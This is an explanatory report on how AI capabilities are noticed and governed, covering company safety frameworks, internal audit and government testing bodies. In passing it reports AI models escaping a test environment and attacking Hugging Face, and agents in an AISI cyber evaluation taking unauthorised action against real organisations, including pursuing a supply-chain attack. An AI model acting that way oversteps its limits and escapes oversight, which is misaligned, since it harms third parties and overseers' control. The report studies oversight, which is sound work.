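Once a model is public, its users try far more things than any testing team could. Outsiders can follow what users try by studying the tools they connect to their agents. Many developers publish these tools in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent use software such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet.

AISI found that the number of public MCP tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. Downloads grew five times as fast, from 80,000 to 14 million, so demand for the tools grew too. The early tools mostly read or analysed information, but later ones increasingly took actions, such as editing files and sending emails. According to a blog post by Pico (2026), the share of use that went to these action tools rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months.

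These numbers show what people want agents to do, but not whether agents can do it. Someone can download a payment tool and find that the agent keeps paying the wrong person. The data also leave out private tools. They are probably most useful for showing testers where to look. If thousands of people connect agents to their bank accounts and no one has a test for handling money, that ability is a good one to test next.

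A user's own account can be much more specific. In February 2026, Faulkner, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Kapoor and colleagues include this project in their survey of open-world evaluations. Faulkner reported in a post that the new version covered 94% of Next.js and had cost $1,100 in API fees. Others who later analyzed the project found persistent security weaknesses and noted that it had depended heavily on tests and software that people had already written.

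An outside user showed, after release, that an agent could rebuild most of a large piece of software for about the price of a laptop. Anthropic can't have been completely surprised, since one of its researchers had Claude build a C compiler that same month for about $20,000. But an experiment inside the company doesn't show what a customer can do on a modest budget.

### From a surprise to a repeatable test

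The routes differ in what they can find and in how much work remains after a discovery.

| Route | What it finds best | When it can start | Cost in these examples | Work left to make a repeatable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks written by a model | Many short, text-based abilities | Before release | $450 for 5,000 proposals | Little, apart from checking the task and its scoring |
| Open-ended expert testing | Long projects in realistic settings | Before release, if the developer gives access | About $1,000 for the app; up to $3,000 in API credits per research question, plus the experts' time | A lot, because there is no scoring rule and the setting may be hard to copy |
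| Reading transcripts | Hidden obstacles and unexpected methods | As soon as a test has run | No new runs, but many hours of reading | Moderate, because the test environment already exists |
| Bounties and open calls | Tasks from unfamiliar professions | Before the model exists | Rewards or grants, plus review | Little, once reviewers have approved the task |
| Evidence from use | What people actually try | After release | Little per observation | A lot, because testers may have to reconstruct the task |

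A cheap scan run by a model before release would complement open-ended tests by experts, because the scan covers many short tasks and the expert tests cover a few long ones. Reading transcripts is worthwhile in any case, because the runs are already paid for.

A tester who sees an agent do something new should save the exact model version, prompts, tools and token budget, then check whether the agent cheated or copied a solution from the internet. Next, the tester should repeat the task, but it is easy to give up too early. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten more attempts will all fail (0.95¹⁰). The tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing another success.

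After that, the tester can write variants with new details so that a model can't answer from memory. The tester can also agree on a scoring rule with people who know the subject. Running older models on the variants shows whether the ability is new or whether nobody had looked for it. ACD has an advantage here because each discovery already includes instructions and a scoring program. Lu and colleagues could run all 1,330 of GPT-4o's task families on Llama 3 8B without changing anything.

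A benchmark soon followed the anecdotal evidence that models could rebuild software. Epoch AI and METR had released *MirrorCode* by that spring, but work on it had probably begun before Faulkner's post, so it doesn't show how fast a team could respond to a real surprise.

The App Store experiment would be much harder to turn into a repeatable test. Fifty-nine more attempts would cost only about $1,500 at $25 each, but they would add 59 unwanted apps to Apple's review queue, which is the problem the researchers had warned Apple about. A repeatable version would need an imitation App Store. It could check the agent's certificates and forms, but a program or people would have to stand in for Apple's reviewers.

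## Who inside an AI company is responsible for noticing a new capability?

When a tester sees a model do something new, someone at the company has to decide whether it matters and what to do about it. OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026 over the hacking ability of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, gives such a result a fixed route:

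1. Before a major release, staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, which indicates that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study by outsiders.
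4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation.
5. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group isn't very independent of the OpenAI leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which can't block them by stalling.

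On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds for hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It ran more tests and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Confirmation took 25 days, but OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools from 7 August, and by the middle of the month it had paused many Astra jobs until it could move them to more secure systems.

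OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it still described the update as future work, while some Astra training continued under its strictest controls. Whether those controls satisfied the rule is a matter of interpretation, and the CEO has the final say unless the board steps in.

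At Anthropic, the main document is a Risk Report, which covers several models at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns the drafting to the company's own subject experts. Other staff look for weaknesses, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for training and release. (The policy is version 3.4, from July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December.)

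| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model? | Staff who run the tests and compile the results | Internal subject experts, who draft the Risk Report |
| Who checks the method? | The Safety Advisory Group | Other staff and usually some outsiders |
| Who decides? | The CEO or a designated person | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What can the board do? | Review the decision and reverse it | It hears after approval, but must approve the report itself if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing |
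| When must outsiders review the work? | When OpenAI thinks a release needs it and a suitable tester is available | When a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information, or when the company's trust asks |
| Which employees find out? | Anyone who asks can get a summary, with limits for sensitive material | At least 200 get the full report, and all staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted one |

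The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. It hears about decisions at the same time as the board. It must also approve going ahead when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. An extra check is sensible here because a company under pressure can nearly always point to a competitor.

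Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. The September 2025 version describes in more detail how the company assesses a model, including an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the February 2025 version, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approved the response to a model approaching a threshold. A council can bring in more expertise than one executive, but it makes it harder to say who was responsible for a bad decision.

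### Does an unlisted ability have an owner?

All of these procedures work best for abilities the company has already listed. OpenAI tracks three kinds: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join them, an ability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- Testers can measure it.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
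- The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to repair.

The second criterion is awkward for capability scanning because an ability that nobody expected usually has no test. OpenAI has a separate list for such cases, called Research Categories, which includes long-range autonomy, self-replication and the ability to underperform deliberately on tests. Staff work on ways to measure these abilities and periodically send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend a change to the main list. The CEO or a designated person decides whether to make the change.

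A company can also remove an ability from the list. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and, in the company's view, called for solutions across society. But the separate framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to match new legal requirements does cover harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems in important positions, and automated research. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Each Risk Report must explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so readers can regularly point out what is missing.

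Anthropic drew attention to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability even though hacking isn't one of the four abilities with a threshold. So a company can notice and act on an ability that has no threshold. But Anthropic was already testing its models for hacking, which made this ability much easier to notice than an entirely unexpected one.

The hypothetical model from earlier, which can control laboratory robots it has never encountered, would be a harder case. At OpenAI it might come under biology, where the Critical threshold includes a model that can make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help. At Anthropic it fits best under automated research, which in principle includes robotics, though the company's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research. A tester who found the ability would have to persuade someone that it belonged in a category,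 and might get a different answer from each specialist.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its framework in certain domains. Anthropic has suggested that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research. Both ideas give a team something to watch before an ability becomes critical, but only in domains the company has already chosen.

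Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy assigns a particular person to look for abilities that aren't already on its list. OpenAI draws suggestions from its own research, outside experts, industry groups and the US government, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can propose updates, but in both cases somebody else has to notice the ability first.

OpenAI has a much clearer procedure for another kind of surprise. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during training or testing. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A company could handle unexpected skills in a similar way, though they rarely need an answer in half an hour. It could assign each odd transcript to a named person, who would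 have, say, a week to dismiss it, investigate it or propose a new category.

### When the company can't tell

Even when a company has listed a threshold, it can be hard to tell whether it has been met. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, that automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

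In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, a company makes two years of progress in one, so the combined effect grows 81-fold (9²).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article about the threshold, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76-fold (9¹·⁹⁷) instead of 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

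METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Anthropic then revised the filing for its stock market listing twice in about two weeks. In the original, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected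 from future models.

So the company had been late at least once, even though it had the best access to the data and a written definition of what to look for. It may have been right to count expectations in November, because a benchmark trend only shows an acceleration after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts for future models.

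The decision also affects whether Anthropic's work needs outside review. Such review is required when Anthropic concludes that a *model* has crossed this threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic based its announcement on future models and excluded its newest one, so it isn't clear whether the requirement applies yet. METR did a review anyway, but Anthropic decides when such a review becomes mandatory.

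### Should testers work apart from developers?

People who have spent months training a model usually want to release it. If they also test it, they may stop looking once the results are reassuring, or unconsciously choose prompts that make the model look safe. An executive with a launch date to meet has similar reasons to accept a weak test. The usual remedy is to have one group build the model, another test it, and someone from neither group decide what to do.

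Anthropic applies a strict version of this idea to its outside reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. An employee who owns shares can't meet that standard, so separation inside a company can only be partial. It still helps, especially if the testers' pay and promotion don't depend on the release.

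The drawback of separating testers from the training team is that they may find out too late what has changed. Suppose a training team starts training a model on simulated company networks. A tester who sits with that team hears about it the same week and adds some hacking tests. A tester in a separate department may hear about it six weeks later, when the finished model arrives for its pre-release check. That delay can add to the detection lag and leaves less time to build a new test.

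OpenAI's recent reorganisation raises the same problem. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

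The two accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, but they agree that senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one subject. This probably brings the specialists closer to the people who train the models. Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the subjects. OpenAI could answer that its head of safety has one, but one executive has much less time than a team to read odd transcripts.

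OpenAI flagged Astra's hacking ability about a week after the reported change, so the new arrangement didn't stop the company from noticing a listed ability. The laboratory robots would be a better test because they fall between biology and general software skills, so each subject's owner could reasonably assume that someone else was handling them.

A company can also try to find evaluators who are both independent and close to the work by bringing in outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's CEO writes that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's. They could hear about a training change early without reporting to the people who made it. Whether they stay independent after a year in the same office will depend on who pays them and who can end the arrangement.

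### Late tests and internal audit

Companies seldom admit to testing badly. The best-documented admission comes from Anthropic (2026), whose page of policy updates still includes a review from October 2024 of how well the company had followed its own rules. The review listed four problems:

- Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy that specified them.
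- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show that the model was a safe distance below the threshold, as the policy required.

Anthropic replied that all four posed minimal risk. It said that the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation and that the new autonomy tasks were better than the old ones. It also began tracking gaps in elicitation and extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of well.

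The three days hardly matter. The missing elicitation is more serious, and Anthropic was judging its own work when it said the omission had probably not hidden much ability. The company deserves credit for publishing the problem. The longer interval is harder to assess because it probably led to better tests, but also made the rule easier to follow and gave a new ability more time to go unnoticed.

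OpenAI disclosed a different kind of gap in August 2026. It had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had left some runs in which a model used tools unmonitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity covered, which gives the company a constant incentive to leave some activity unmonitored.

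Banks and other large companies typically use internal auditors to find such gaps. These auditors are employees, but they report to the board instead of the managers whose work they examine. They check whether the company has done what it told the board it was doing, but they don't run the tests themselves.

An internal auditor at an AI company could compare the full list of training runs with the list of monitored runs, which would have exposed OpenAI's gap. The auditor could also pick ten evaluations at random and check whether each used the elicitation methods in the company's guidelines. To measure the company's own part of the detection lag, the auditor could take an unexpected result from six months ago and trace who heard about it, when they heard and what they did. None of these frameworks requires this measurement.

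Anthropic and OpenAI already have some oversight, but neither company's policy creates a permanent audit staff that works for the board. Anthropic reviews its own compliance regularly and commissions an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers only procedure, so it could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without assessing the report's quality. Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and the board gets a summary every quarter. Staff can send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. OpenAI's employees can also report concerns, and its board committee can demand reports from management.

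Internal audit has drawbacks. It takes time from people who are already busy, and auditors can become too friendly with management. Auditors also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a weak test, and anyone with that knowledge could be running evaluations instead. Even if an auditor finds every procedure in order, the company might still miss a capability that its procedures don't cover.

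### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3

Internal audit works best when there are firm rules to check. Critics argue that Anthropic gave up its most important firm rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this commitment and notes that such company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A change to Anthropic's policy can therefore influence what lawmakers think is reasonable to ask of all AI companies.

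Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. It lists its own plans as goals in a public roadmap and will report its progress towards them. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model.

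In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to influence the company somewhat, but sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of the new version. The first was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The other two were that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards by itself. Anthropic also argued that if careful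 developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

The dispute over 1.97 and 2 a few months later showed that the ambiguity is real, but it's a better argument for clearer thresholds or outside judges than for weaker promises. Anthropic's announcement also contains good evidence for its critics. The company credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons requests, because it had treated them as a requirement for launching a model. It hopes that public goals will create similar pressure. They may, but a team that misses a public goal has to explain itself and can still launch.

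In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November, although no rule forced it to, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the fear that Anthropic would only ever use its flexibility as an excuse to continue. However, the pause is narrower than the one in the old promise, which covered development as well as deployment.

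For people looking for new capabilities, the biggest change is what happens after a positive test result. Under the old policy, a result above a threshold triggered stricter safeguards, and a pause if the company couldn't provide them. Under the new one, the result goes into a report as evidence, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh it against the benefits of going ahead. Testers may find it easier to report a worrying result that won't automatically stop a launch, but executives can also overrule them more easily.

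## Which outside bodies are responsible, and what can they compel?

When a company overlooks a new ability, or notices it and releases the model anyway, most of the people at risk don't work there. Whittlestone and Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should continuously measure AI systems themselves, because otherwise they depend on the industry for information and regulate too late. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined possible sources of such information in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2023), including developers' disclosures and incident reports.

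Britain set up its institute later that year, and other governments followed. The institutes differ a lot in their power to make developers give them access to a model.

| Place | Who tracks capabilities | Access to models before release | What a company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | Voluntary | Nothing specific to frontier AI |
| US (federal) | CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, and the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified hacking tests | Voluntary | Report security incidents, according to a White House task force |
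| California | Nobody tests models; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | None | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, and report serious incidents |
| New York | Nobody tests models; a new office in the financial regulator will receive reports | None | Much the same from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for incidents |
| EU | The AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel | The AI Office can demand it in some circumstances | Assess risks, report incidents, hand over information, and restrict or withdraw a model if ordered to |

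### Britain's voluntary access

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* tasked AISI with ensuring that progress in frontier AI did not catch the country "off guard". The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No law obliges developers to show it anything, so it relies on agreements. By September 2025 it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind that December and one with Microsoft in May 2026.

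Companies have good reasons to cooperate. A state body can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that no private evaluator has, and a favourable report from a respected tester is useful when a company launches a model.

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to certain US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

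The US wanted to secure its own systems before foreign partners got the models. That is a fair reason for a short head start, but the head start uses up time that Britain's AISI needs. In the invented example of the laboratory robots, AISI needed 30 days to run a finished test and interpret the results. If the company launches the model as soon as the US review ends, AISI can only start on launch day, and the public will have the model for a month before AISI has its findings.

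AISI can still test a public model as any customer can, with the safeguards on. It also published results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the Politico story.

The dispute seems to have ended quickly. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. By early December, AISI had published findings from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. So both companies were cooperating again, but British access still depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government.

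### The testing pause

AISI had another problem that summer, which legal powers would not have solved. In August 2026 it found that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach other people's systems by tampering with software they install.

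AISI disclosed the incident and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The pause came at a bad time, because OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's top threshold for hacking. AISI resumed most of the work in October, after changing the security of its test environment, and said some improvements were still to come.

A regulator with the right to demand any model would face the same difficulty, because the models most worth testing are also the most dangerous to test. Testers need isolated networks, staff to monitor the runs, and clear rules for stopping them. NIST has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

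### What AISI can do with its findings

Since AISI can't order a company to change anything, it publishes advice. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from 12 October, sets out the problems AISI sees coming for developers, the technical practices it considers most urgent, and how it will work with industry to develop them. A company can ignore the paper without breaking any rule, but the paper could still gain some legal weight indirectly, because California's law requires large developers to explain how they use accepted best practice.

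AISI can also go straight to ministers. On 29 November its two directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). According to the letter, companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

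Reporting, the last part of the detection lag, took only a day here. But the letter was about a broad trend that the companies were already discussing in public. A finding about one narrow skill would probably have to pass through more offices before reaching a prime minister.

Warnings can also get stronger as people repeat them. The claim that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" is attributed to AISI in the Straits Times article. In the transcript, the claim is Burnham's own, and he makes it after quoting a passage in which AISI calls the prospect highly uncertain.

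Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Verification could involve outside experts working inside the companies. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a compact. The principles do not currently give AISI any new right to see a model.

### Washington's voluntary tests

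NIST now calls the US testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is better known as CAISI, from its earlier name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The name changed after an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI.

CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It helps develop guidelines and voluntary standards, and makes voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024.

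These agreements don't allow CAISI to seize a model or block its release. But CAISI doesn't need the developer's permission to run a model whose weights are published. CAISI and AISI ran Kimi K3's published weights for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Cybersecurity Dive describes the new agreements as a significant reversal for an administration that had earlier scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and also considered requiring reviews of all new models.

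The executive order that followed in June, EO 14409, kept participation voluntary. It assigns a small group of national security officials to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they give the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

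In the invented example, thirty days would be just enough time to use a finished test, but not to build a new one. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a sudden, large improvement in biology would not make a model a covered frontier model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for having the director of the NSA both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already hold defence contracts, have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers.

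This would add time to a short process, though the Federation considers the delay manageable. The centres would also be more independent of the companies than of the government, because under the proposal the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could still find technical errors, which no one outside the process can do now.

The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models on it. But outsiders can't tell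 whether the classified tests allow enough tokens or are already saturated. The government could publish the token budgets without revealing any tasks.

### Is it really voluntary?

The federal government has more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. It asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

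All of this concerns who gets a model. It gives officials a lot of control after someone has noticed a dangerous ability, but doesn't require anyone to look for one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on the day of the executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the accord and the order as separate documents. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

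Outside auditors could be useful, but like internal ones, they would miss abilities that no procedure covers. The companies also have to hire them a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may not know what to check.

The White House's AI task force went further on 9 October, saying developers must report security incidents involving their models. It is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't.

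### Duties under state law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to:

- publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and then follow it;
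- publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months;
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

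The law protects employees who report certain dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Most company safety policies began as voluntary promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one. SB 53 makes such a policy compulsory for large developers, but they still choose most of the thresholds and tests. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own policy but can't run the model to check whether the policy missed something.

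California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, which is far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. An ability could therefore be dangerous enough for California's law but not for OpenAI's list of tracked abilities. However, the law covers only certain kinds of danger, mainly expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or violent crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model that escapes its developer's control.

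The summaries about internal use are probably the most valuable part for capability scanning, because they cover models the public has never seen. They may still contain little about a new ability. The company decides what its assessment covers, and the office that receives the summaries mostly prepares for earthquakes and wildfires.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties largely match California's, but a company has only 72 hours to report an incident. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

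Under both laws, an incident is something that has already gone wrong. If a tester discovers that a model could help crash a power grid, but nobody has tried to use it that way, the discovery belongs in a risk assessment and normally doesn't trigger the 72-hour or 15-day reporting deadline.

### What the EU can compel

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

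The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, with powers that began to apply in August 2026. It can proceed in steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the normal interface or by other technical means, including source code.
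3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million. In California, fines would reach a similar total only after roughly 900 or more violations.

The Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how a developer can meet its duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

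Signatories give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks by the time the model goes on the market, and they generally have to involve independent evaluators. Under the Code, they must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to a duty to search for unlisted abilities, although the company does the searching.

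A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office may then demand information or test the model. This route suits unexpected capabilities because the panel doesn't have to wait for an accident, and the capability doesn't have to be listed in a company's framework. But the panel needs evidence to send an alert, and the AI Office doesn't have to act on one. The panel's members also have other jobs and get no automatic access to unreleased models.

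The EU's powers also mainly cover models that companies place on the European market. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, which may have kept it outside the AI Office's authority. Staff and money also limit what the Office can do. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for outside help with evaluating these risks, enough for many tests but not for a permanent laboratory on AISI's scale.

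### Evaluators without a mandate

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links ten governments' testing bodies, has run joint tests, including one on whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on good practice. The Network can't compel companies to provide models or members to test them. Its main benefit is that governments can more easily use each other's results when they test in the same way.

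METR and Epoch AI have no public mandate. They chose this work and can stop at any time. Yet much of what the public knows about the speed of AI progress comes from METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index.

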